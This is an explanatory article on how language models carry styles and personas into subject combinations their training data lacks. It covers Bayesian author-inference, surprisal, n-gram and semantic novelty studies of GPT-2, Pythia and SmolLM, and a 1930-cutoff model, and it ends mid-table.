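# How language models carry a style or persona into settings their training data lacks

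## What it means for a model to write outside its training data

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on books, web pages, code and forum threads, from which it learns both facts and styles of writing, such as the tone of a legal notice, the spelling of a historical period, or the voice of a polite assistant. It can apply a style to subjects, formats and situations that never appeared with that style in the training text. Often nobody notices, but sometimes the result looks so odd that people suspect a fault in the model. To tell whether they are right, one has to know what the training text lacked and how improbable the output was.

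A language model predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. To write anything, even a chatbot's longest essay, a program repeatedly runs the model, draws one token from the distribution and adds it to the text.

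Training starts with pre-training, which adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. The result is usually called a base model, the term used in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). A base model has no single character and continues whatever kind of text it is given, such as a recipe or a quarrel. Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from it by laying out the input as a dialogue. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Post-training goes further by changing the weights, using example answers or rewards, so that the assistant responds the way developers prefer. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

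A prompt can change a model's output without changing its weights. If a prompt contains ten questions with rhyming answers, followed by an eleventh question, the model will probably answer that one in rhyme too. Picking up a task, format or manner from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. An odd manner in a model's output can therefore come from the weights, the prompt, or both.

A style is a set of choices in wording, form and tone that recur across subjects. A persona is a pattern of behaviour that is consistent across tasks and fits a short description of a character, such as "a cheerful pedant". A post-trained model's default persona is the assistant character it shows when no prompt asks for another.

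### Three kinds of absence

A model's training distribution is the range of texts, and of combinations of features within texts, that it was trained on. An input or situation is out of distribution when that range lacks it or almost lacks it. This is hard to establish in practice because nobody can read a web-scale corpus to check. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories by OpenAI's model GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos, and then adding typos to the test stories. The typos are therefore out of distribution by construction. For a commercial model, one usually has to argue that something is out of distribution, and the argument depends on what kind of thing is supposed to be absent.

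Training data may lack an element, meaning a word or fact that never occurs, or a combination of elements that occur only separately. If a model's training text ends in 1930, for example, smartphones are a missing element. Medieval bestiaries and software bug reports both appear on the web, but a bug report in the style of a bestiary may not. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) makes the same distinction with strings of letters. If the training string is A P P L, then P A L P is a new arrangement of known letters, while A P P Y contains a new element, the letter Y.

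A situation can be missing from the training data even when every word in it is familiar. When a model talks to a copy of itself, the conversation may be ordinary English about ordinary subjects, but hardly anyone who contributed to the training text was ever in that position. Traits that seldom appear in fiction, according to Marks and colleagues, include coordinating with many copies of oneself and being comfortable without persistent memory. Whatever a model writes in such situations comes from text about other ones.

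It matters what the training data lacks, because recombining familiar skills doesn't supply a missing one. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on basic data-structure skills and tested them on harder tasks that needed skills outside the training set, such as building a tree over points in two dimensions. Transfer was weak. The trained models also showed only modest gains over the base model when the problems were reworded as realistic natural-language stories.

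### Why missing combinations are ordinary

There are 100 million ways to combine 1,000 styles, 1,000 subjects and 100 formats, and more if the mood, period or intended reader also varies.

The count alone doesn't prove that any combination is missing. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from the company Essential AI, holds 24 trillion tokens of web text, an average of 240,000 for each of the 100 million cells, but the text isn't spread evenly. Suppose that one document in a million has a given style, one in a million has a given subject and one in a hundred has a given format. If these features occur independently, all three should appear together in one document in 10<sup>14</sup>. At a thousand tokens per document, the dataset has 24 billion documents, so the expected number of examples is about 0.00024, and the dataset probably contains none.

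The independence assumption roughly holds at a coarse level. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, or 576 pairs, and measured how much a page's topic reveals about its format. The result was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), though some pairs were predictably linked, such as software development and documentation. A finer style may well be more closely tied to its subject, in which case unusual pairings are even rarer than multiplying the separate frequencies of style and subject suggests.

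Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned this arithmetic into a test. They asked models for a few sentences on a random topic that also displayed several random language skills: a passage about sewing, for instance, with a metaphor, a red herring and a piece of formal logic. From a list of 1,000 skills one can choose four in more than 10<sup>10</sup> ways and five in more than 10<sup>12</sup>. For their own, shorter list they estimated frequencies in RedPajama, an open training corpus. After they dropped the commonest skills, the average skill had a frequency of at most 0.0144, the average topic one of at most 0.0022, and the corpus had at most 50 billion sentences. Multiplying out for five skills and one topic gives

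$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07$$

which is the expected number of examples of a typical combination. GPT-4 earned full marks on about 12% of such prompts. Since at most 7% or so of the combinations could have been in the corpus, more than a third of its successes had to be new. The estimate does lean on independence between skills, which they checked only for pairs, and on RedPajama standing in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data. With six skills the expected number falls to 0.001 against a success rate of 8%, a wide enough margin to absorb a good deal of error.

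Models do not always handle missing combinations well. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for controlling several attributes of a text at once and found that performance generally dropped noticeably on attribute combinations left out of training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reported that skills a model had learned separately could work together with partners from their training, but not with partners held out of it. A given model therefore has to be tested to find out whether it can produce a combination its training data lacks.

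### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a text is for the model, which is separate from whether the text is absent from the training data. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text, in bits, and one can compute it exactly whenever the model's probabilities are available. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add.

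Say a model splits "a quiet frog" into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/64 and 1/1,024, each in light of the tokens before it. The surprisals are 2, 6 and 10 bits, 18 in all, which corresponds to one chance in 262,144. The phrase takes up 12 bytes, one for each letter and space, so it comes to 1.5 bits per byte. Dividing by length makes short and long texts comparable, and using bytes instead of tokens does the same for models that cut text up differently. (N-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-word sequences that do not occur in the training data, measures newness against the corpus and needs no model at all.)

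High surprisal alone doesn't make a text strange, though. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with coin flips. A fair coin produces TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT with the same probability, 1 in 256, so each has a surprisal of 8 bits, but most people think the first looks more random. The sequences differ only when we compare the fair coin with another explanation. A process that follows a short recipe, such as "one head, then all tails", would produce HTTTTTTT far more often than a fair coin does, whereas TTHTHHTH has no comparably short recipe. The paper therefore defines a sequence's randomness as the difference between its log-probability under a random process and its log-probability under a non-random one.

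Almost any particular paragraph, even a dull one, is extremely improbable, so it is more informative to ask which source would have made it likely.

### Inferring the writer from the text

Training corpora include writers with conflicting views and styles, but a single document usually has one author who writes in one manner. A model can therefore predict the rest of a document better if it infers from the opening what kind of writer produced it. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning originates in this kind of inference: during pre-training, a model must infer a hidden concept that runs through each document, and when it is later given a prompt, it uses the same inference to identify what the examples have in common.

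Andreas recast the idea in terms of authors and demonstrated it with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. The articles it generated fell into the three types in nearly equal shares (31%, 33% and 36%), and a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for one type made the network write that type's propositions 89% of the time. So the network had a usable representation of who was writing, though it was trained only to predict the next token.

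Real prose contains many clues of this sort. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Accuracy depended heavily on the model's exposure to the author. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and under 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. These models were answering a direct question, so the result shows that the text contains the information and that a model can extract it. They may not use it in the same way when nobody asks.

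Written out, the view is one line. Let *x* be the text so far, *y* a possible continuation and *c* a kind of writer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The model's prediction of what comes next is an average of the predictions for each kind of writer, weighted by how probable that writer is given the text so far. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with "latent concepts" in place of writers. The weights change according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of one writer over another by how many times more likely the new evidence is under the first writer than under the second.

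Suppose the odds that a text comes from an unusual kind of writer start at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. Each of the next five tokens is three times as likely under the unusual writer as under an ordinary one, given the tokens before it. Together, the five tokens multiply the odds by 243.

| Tokens seen | Odds, unusual to ordinary | Probability of the unusual writer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
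| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

Just five tokens can greatly change the probability of the next word, even though none of them identifies the writer on its own. If the unusual writer produces "alas" once in 50 tokens and the ordinary one once in 10,000, the averaged probability of "alas" starts at about 0.0003, or 11.7 bits of surprisal. After the five tokens it is about 0.014, or 6.1 bits. An "alas" in a reply about car insurance may therefore look absurd in isolation but have fairly low surprisal given the few words before it.

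All of this describes how a model behaves, and does not show that it computes the sum or anything like it. Bigelow and Lubana's group point out that a model might instead settle on the single most probable hypothesis and ignore the others. They found abrupt switches in the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that fit this better than smooth averaging.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether base models update by the right amount. It measured, for example, how they shift between Shakespeare and Jane Austen as someone's favourite author once the text mentions a preference for social observers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the shifts had a correlation of 0.74 with those Bayes' rule requires, but were less than half the proper size (a slope of 0.46). If the same shortfall applied to the example above, five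 tokens would lift the unusual writer from 1% to about 11%, not 71%. The worked example is therefore probably right about the direction of the shift, but much less reliable about its speed.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, go further and reject the Bayesian account. They test models on data whose order carries no information, such as the outcomes of separate patients in a trial. If a Bayesian forecaster first imagines outcomes for more patients, its forecast should stay the same on average, because imagined data add no information. GPT-4 and several other models failed this test in certain settings, and their forecasts drifted as the imagined sequences grew longer. This is hard to reconcile with exact Bayesian inference. It is less damaging to the loose version, which requires only that models give more weight to likelier writers.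 The test also requires data whose order doesn't matter, and order does matter in ordinary prose.

On the other side, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers, the network design behind most current language models, matched the exact Bayesian answer to within a fraction of a bit on tasks built to have one. The architecture can therefore do Bayesian inference, at least when trained for it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that the stated beliefs of large general models generally violate Bayes' rule when the models answer without reasoning, and that performance improves drastically once they can reason at length and run code. Doing the calculation step by step on request differs from doing it implicitly between one token and the next.

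Even a perfect Bayesian model would need p(*y* | *c*), the forecast for a given kind of writer, and the training text doesn't contain that forecast for a subject no such writer ever wrote about. The model has to extend the writer's habits to the new subject. How well it does so depends on whether it learned a representation of the writer's manner that is separable from the subjects that manner appeared with in training. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether training produces such a representation.

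## How new model text is: GPT-2, Pythia and SmolLM checked against their training data

When a model writes in a familiar style about an unfamiliar subject, the result is worth explaining only if the model didn't copy the passage. Checking for copying requires the training data, which the makers of commercial chatbots seldom publish. Researchers have therefore done much of the checking on models whose training text they could search: OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and two open families of models, Pythia and SmolLM. Nearly all the longer word sequences that GPT-2 and Pythia write are new, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the same is true of nearly anything a person writes. People who call an output surprising may also mean something other than that it is new.

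### Four meanings of "surprising"

An output may be absent from the training data, improbable under a model of human text, unlike what people write for the same prompt, or contrary to what experts predicted. An output can easily fit one of these descriptions and not another. For example, a shopping list of eleven random items is almost certainly absent from any corpus, but it surprises nobody.

To show that something is absent from a model's training data, researchers search the data for the same words or for passages with a similar meaning. Guessing without a search is unreliable. For example, some research on how children learn language assumes that a learner who uses "becomed" or "teached" must have made the word up, because learners never come across it. But in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text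 and found the incorrect regular form of all 92 basic irregular verbs in English. When the training data is secret, researchers search a large sample of the web instead. A match shows that the text was available to copy, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model never trained on it.

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is, but a word can have high surprisal just because it's rare. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared surprisal with scores for how novel people find a metaphor, using the smallest Pythia model at different stages of its training. The word's rarity in the training data had a correlation of about 0.63 with the scores throughout. Surprisal became a worse guide to novelty with more training, as its correlation fell from 0.62 after 268 million tokens to 0.46 by 15 billion. Genre also matters, because a metaphor that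 looks novel in an academic text might be conventional in fiction (*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, 2026).

Comparing a model with people requires human answers to the same prompts or, for a historical style, authentic passages from the period. In the simplest version, people supply the next word of a sentence and researchers compare their choices with the model's probabilities. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that people's choices correlate only weakly with counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The smallest Pythia model's predictions correlated with those counts at 0.57, and those of a model forty times larger at 0.44. So a small model's probabilities partly reflect how common a phrase is, and the model may give a low probability to a continuation that people would readily write.

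In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots thousands of everyday writing tasks and measured how much of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. The average was 7% to 15%, depending on the model. They compared these answers with stories and explanations that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompts, and with film reviews from IMDb. The median human text had no such overlap, but the average for human film reviews was over 7% because some IMDb reviewers had plagiarised theirs. Prompts for explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as prompts for creative writing, so comparing a chatbot's tutorials with people's short stories would mostly measure the difference between those two kinds of writing.

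Expert prediction is simple to measure in principle. Specialists write down what they expect before they see the output, and someone scores their forecasts. But people usually notice odd outputs without having made a forecast, and once they have seen an output, they are bad at recalling what they would have predicted. A failed forecast may also reflect a gap in the expert's knowledge of the training data. For example, a linguist might fail to predict that GPT-2 would write "becomed" because they wrongly assumed the word was absent from its training text.

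### A small example of n-gram novelty

A text of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 sequences of *n* words (n-grams), so its n-gram novelty is

$$\text{novelty}_n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the text that do not occur in the training data}}{L - n + 1}$$

Suppose the training corpus has only two sentences, "the vicar waters roses at dawn" and "the butcher waters roses at night". A model writes "the vicar waters roses at night". The table compares that sentence with a scrambled version, "night roses the at waters vicar".

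| n | New n-grams in the sentence | New n-grams in the scrambled version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The model's sentence is new, but this shows only in sequences of five or more words, because every shorter sequence comes from one of the two originals. In the gibberish, every sequence of two or more words is new. A paraphrase such as "a clergyman sprinkles his flowers after dark" would score even higher for novelty, since none of its words is in the corpus, although it means much the same as the model's sentence.

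The example also shows why this measure can't determine whether a style and a subject ever occurred together in the training data. The new combination here is "vicar" with "night", four words apart. A style is spread over whole paragraphs, and almost every sequence that long is new, whether or not the training data combines that style with that subject.

N-gram novelty also doesn't measure repetition between outputs. McCoy's group distinguish novelty from diversity because a model that produced the same new sentence forever would be perfectly novel and not at all diverse. A milder form of this occurs in practice, when models reuse a construction in new sentences. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had GPT models write papers based on the abstracts of existing ones. Outside the abstract, the results shared almost no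 13-word sequences with the originals, and no sentence containing "rather than" shared one around that phrase. An n-gram count treats each such sentence as new, even when a reader has met the construction ten times and recognises it as a habit.

### RAVEN: GPT-2 and smaller models

When McCoy's group began this work, people disagreed about how much language models copy. Some critics called the models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together memorised text, but GPT-2's well-known story about scientists finding talking unicorns in the Andes seemed unlikely to be a copy of anything. The group's test suite, RAVEN, counts how much of a model's text is missing from its training data, so the question no longer had to be argued from individual examples.

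The study used four models. Three were small networks of different designs, all trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. The fourth was the largest version of GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI allowed searches of that training text. Each model received 1,000 openings from documents it had not trained on and wrote roughly 1,000 words after each. The human baseline was the original text that followed each opening. Anything that occurred in the training data or earlier in the same document counted as copied.

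| Share that is new | Human text | Model text |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences (Wikipedia models) | 6% | 2–3% |
| Three-word sequences (Wikipedia models) | 31% | 17–22% |
| Grammatical links between two words (Wikipedia models) | 13% | 7–8% |
| Grammatical links between two words (GPT-2) | 5% | 3% |
| Structure of the whole sentence (Wikipedia models) | 82% | 83–87% |
| Structure of the whole sentence (GPT-2) | 65% | 67% |

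A grammatical link here is a pair of words and the relation between them, such as "dog" as the subject of "barked". The models reused familiar links more than people did. But their overall sentence structures were new as often as people's or slightly more often, and so were their sequences of more than six words. Even in ordinary Wikipedia articles, most sentences have a structure that no sentence in the training set has.

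The results depended on how the program chose each word. For the figures above, it drew only from the 40 most likely candidates at each step, a common setting at the time. When it drew from the model's full distribution, the models' text was more novel than people's at every length. Every change of setting that raised novelty, including this one, lowered the estimated quality.

GPT-2 builds words from smaller pieces, which let it coin "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". About 96% of its new words were well formed, against 99% of the new words in human text. It chose correctly between *-s* and *-es* in 72 of 74 new plurals, though it also wrote "752th". In a few cases it added a prefix or a plural ending to a word that occurred in the prompt but nowhere in the training data, so it must have learned these separately from the words they usually go with. To use a style in a new setting, a model must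 likewise separate it from its usual content. Elsewhere GPT-2 seems to have worked by analogy. After a prompt that contained the Spanish word "torero", it wrote "tearingros", as if the "tore" in "torero" were the past tense of "tear".

GPT-2 also learned to often put coined words in quotation marks. In GPT-2's text, a word absent from the training data was about 13 times as likely to be in quotation marks as words in general, compared with about 10 times in human text.

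GPT-2's new text was weakest in meaning. McCoy and colleagues judged 7% of its new words clearly unsuitable for their context, compared with 0.1% of the new words in human text. When GPT-2 spelled out a new acronym, the letters matched the name 28% of the time, compared with 81% for people.

The models sometimes copied their training data. Several of GPT-2's passages, each over 1,000 words long, occur there in full. Copied passages of 100 words or more had appeared in the training data over ten times on average, whereas a random 100-word passage typically appears once. The Wikipedia set, for example, contains 159 formulaic articles about a single annual rowing race. It is therefore risky to treat any one impressive passage as original without searching the training data. This pattern also suggests that copying is most likely in boilerplate and other text that people copy.

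### Pythia and the effect of size and sampling

GPT-2 was trained on very little text by later standards. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) repeated the check on Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. All eight were trained on the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, code and e-mail totalling 334 billion tokens.

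Searching a corpus of that size for every sequence of every length would take far too long, so their tool, Rusty-DAWG, first turns the corpus into a graph in which every sequence that occurs is a path. To check a text, the program moves along the graph one token at a time. When no path continues with the next token, it drops tokens from the front of the current sequence until one does. The time this takes depends on the length of the text, not the size of the corpus. For each token, the program outputs the length of the longest sequence ending there that occurs in the training data. For "the vicar waters roses at night" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4. The drop at the end marks where the sentence switches from one original to the other. N-gram novelty for every *n* can be calculated from these lengths.

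A quarter of the Pile's held-out test documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% appeared there in full. So for the human baseline, Merrill's team also used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was completed.

| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's text (12 billion weights) | New in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
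| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia's text had slightly more new sequences than human text at lengths up to four tokens, and fewer at longer lengths. This is the reverse of RAVEN's main result. Merrill and his co-authors suggest that the larger models and data may be responsible, but differences in method probably explain much of it. Merrill's team sampled from the model's full distribution by default, and with that setting RAVEN also found more new short sequences in model text than in human text. RAVEN's human baseline came from held-out parts of the training corpora, and duplicates in such text make people look less original at long lengths. When Merrill's team compared Pythia with held-out documents from the Pile, Pythia's text had more new sequences at every length, as the RAVEN models' text had under full sampling.

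Larger Pythia models copied more from their training data. The longest sequence ending at a given token that also appeared in that data averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human text written after the data. The smallest model probably had shorter matches than the human text because it is worse at finishing familiar phrases, not because it is more original. RAVEN had found no clear trend across the four sizes of GPT-2.

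The sampling settings mattered more than model size. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one. At the standard temperature of 1, 93% of Pythia's ten-token sequences were new, compared with 71% at 0.5 and 69% at zero. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations going and returns the most probable, was the extreme case. With eight candidates, it produced one document that contained 408 consecutive tokens from the training data.

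When Pythia's training data contained the whole of a sequence longer than ten tokens, the model's average surprisal at the last token was about half what it was when the data contained all but that token. Any decoding setting that favours likely tokens therefore also favours sequences from the training data. Many of the copies were boilerplate, such as a software licence whose opening occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

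The effect of temperature may not carry over to chatbots. Aerni and colleagues found that temperature had a negligible effect on how much web text the models they tested reproduced. Perhaps post-training had already concentrated the probabilities so much that lowering the temperature changed little, but they didn't test that explanation.

### SmolLM and the search for similar meaning

A model could reword all of its training data and still get a high n-gram novelty score. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to the model's output. They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, small models with fully public pre-training data, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

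Their test first cuts the entire training corpus into passages of 512 tokens. A separate network converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program does the same for a text the model has written and retrieves the 100 training passages with the closest embeddings. This step is fast but crude, because a single list of numbers represents a whole passage.

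The program then reranks the 100 passages. It cuts them and the model's text into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, and a slower, more precise network compares the pieces token by token. For each piece of model text, the program keeps the score of the closest match.

That score means little by itself. Even a text by someone who has never seen the corpus will resemble something in several hundred billion words, and the resemblance varies with the length and type of text. So the last step runs human text that is not in the corpus through the same procedure and takes the median of its closest-match scores:

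$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{\text{similarity of the model's text to its closest match}}{\text{median similarity of unseen human text to its closest match}}$$

If a piece of model text scores 0.66 and the median for unseen human text of that length is 0.60, its calibrated score is 1.1, meaning it is 10% closer to the training data than human text typically is. A calibrated score of 1 means the model's text is about as new as a person's.

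SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human document from its first 1,000 tokens, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Without a document to continue, both models wrote text closer to their training data, though the gap mostly narrowed as the pieces got longer. A prompt with specific content evidently pushes a model away from its most typical output. This matters for odd styles because they nearly always appear in response to something specific.

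Davydov's team conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had found. That is right if "draw on" includes writing about the same things in the same order, but this kind of similarity isn't evidence that the model used any particular passage. A model generating without a prompt tends to pick a common subject, and a 500-token explanation of a common subject will resemble many others.

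Nonsense counts as new here too, since it resembles nothing in the corpus. The team therefore also tested school mathematics, factual questions and rewriting tasks, and kept only the answers that were correct or, for rewriting, close enough to a reference answer. On these tasks, models with instruction tuning (post-training on examples of instructions and good responses) gave considerably more novel answers than the base models.

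Some of this novelty may only be apparent, because an assistant persona can look new when the examples it came from are in a dataset that wasn't searched. In one of the paper's examples, the SmolLM2 base model was asked how many people are in its family and answered that it had no comment, which scored as very close to the training data. The tuned model answered that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences to share, which scored as new. But the searchable corpus contained only pre-training text, and the paper notes that fine-tuning may have taught such answers explicitly.

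### What expert writers make of new phrases

Creativity research usually requires a creative product to be appropriate as well as novel. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well n-gram novelty predicts both together. It collected 8,618 annotations from 26 professional writers who read short passages of fiction closely. Half of the passages in the main study came from *New Yorker* stories. The open models OLMo and OLMo-2 wrote the other half from one-sentence summaries of those stories, with instructions to imitate the author's style. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

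Among the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of the judgements did not rate the expression creative. For 79% of those expressions, none of the writers who read them found them creative. Creative phrases were rare overall, though, since the writers called only about 7% of the marked expressions novel. The odds of a creative rating nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty, but that isn't enough to identify a creative phrase. About 8% of the creative expressions were in the lowest quarter for n-gram novelty, including a line that describes the bottom of the heart as the place "where blood gathers".

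In human fiction, n-gram novelty had no detectable relation to whether an expression fitted its context. In the models' fiction, newer expressions fitted less well, and for OLMo-2 the odds of fitting fell by almost 40% with each standard deviation of novelty. People seem to fit unusual phrases to the rest of a passage more reliably than the models did. A smaller follow-up tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, leading models of 2025. GPT-5 wrote of morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a new expression that annotators marked as not making sense in context. The odds of a creative rating were about half as high for these two models as for the human writers, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only five passages from each model.

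One remedy is to score newness and quality together. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of the share of unseen n-grams and a quality score, which is low if either is low. A text with 90% unseen n-grams and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, and the scrambled vicar example gets zero if its quality is zero. Larger models and post-trained models score higher on this measure. This is consistent with the finding that larger Pythia models copy more, because a gain in quality can outweigh a loss in newness. The paper also warns against relying on non-expert judges, who may prefer text that the model has memorised.

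### How often a striking output occurs

All of these studies count how often a model does something across many texts. Most people hear about odd outputs through screenshots, which show that an output occurred but give almost no information about how common it is.

If a model gives a certain absurd reply in one conversation out of 10,000, it will do so about 100 times in a million conversations. Somebody who tests the model 50 times has a 0.5% chance of seeing the reply, and may reasonably conclude that a screenshot of it is fake. Aerni and colleagues found a rate like this in practice, with roughly 0.01% of their generated texts containing a string of 1,000 or more characters that exists on the web.

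Sharing distorts the picture further. If users post one in five of the absurd replies and one in 100,000 of the ordinary ones, a million conversations yield about 20 absurd posts and 10 ordinary ones. Absurd replies then make up two-thirds of the posts, although they occur in only 0.01% of conversations.

We can also ask how well a single screenshot distinguishes between two possible rates, assuming the same million conversations and sharing habits.

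| True rate | Expected occurrences | Expected posts | Chance of at least one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 18% |

A screenshot is almost certain to exist at either of the two higher rates, so finding one doesn't help distinguish between them, even though they differ by a factor of 100. It raises the odds of either rate over a rate of one in a million by a factor of only five or six. The number of posts would be better evidence if people's habits stayed the same, but once an odd reply becomes a joke, users look for it and post every instance they find.

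A screenshot may also leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for absurd replies.

Finding out how often something happens requires drawing conversations at random and counting. Rare outputs need a large sample. It takes about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 reply even once. If a reply doesn't appear in 300 conversations, that rules out only rates above about 1%.

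## A model trained on text from before 1931 meets later subjects

A search can show whether a corpus contains a given sentence, but showing that a whole subject is missing is much harder, because the subject could appear in any wording. A cutoff date makes this easier. If every document dates from before 1931, none can discuss the moon landing or the programming language Python, so no search is needed.

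*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. The team also trained a model of the same design, with the same amount of computation, on modern web text. Differences between the two models should therefore come from their training data.

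The two collections differ in more than their dates. On average, talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the mix of subjects and from transcription errors, since the whole corpus had to be transcribed from paper. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So when talkie fails at something modern, the cause may not be that the subject is missing from its training data.

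A cutoff only guarantees that the training data lacks things that did not exist yet, which are missing elements. The data may still contain unusual combinations of older things, since somebody may well have written a comic patent application for a beehive in 1890. It may also contain words that later acquired new meanings, such as "computer", an old word for a person who calculates.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 cannot replace a training cutoff. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question.

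In April 2026, talkie's makers hoped to release a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and no larger version seems to have appeared by early December.

### Surprisal before and after the cutoff

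To see how talkie handles events after its training cutoff, Levine's group measured the model's surprisal, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They then averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The delay makes sense if events of the 1930s mostly involved people, countries and institutions that newspapers had already covered by 1930. The plateau probably occurs because talkie can predict grammar and common words whatever the subject. Once all the names and events in a sentence are unfamiliar, a date fifty years later can't make them much more unfamiliar.

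Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They tested talkie, their own TypewriterLM and, for comparison, a modern model, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English dating from 1700 to 1913.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff | Ratio |
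|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base model) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
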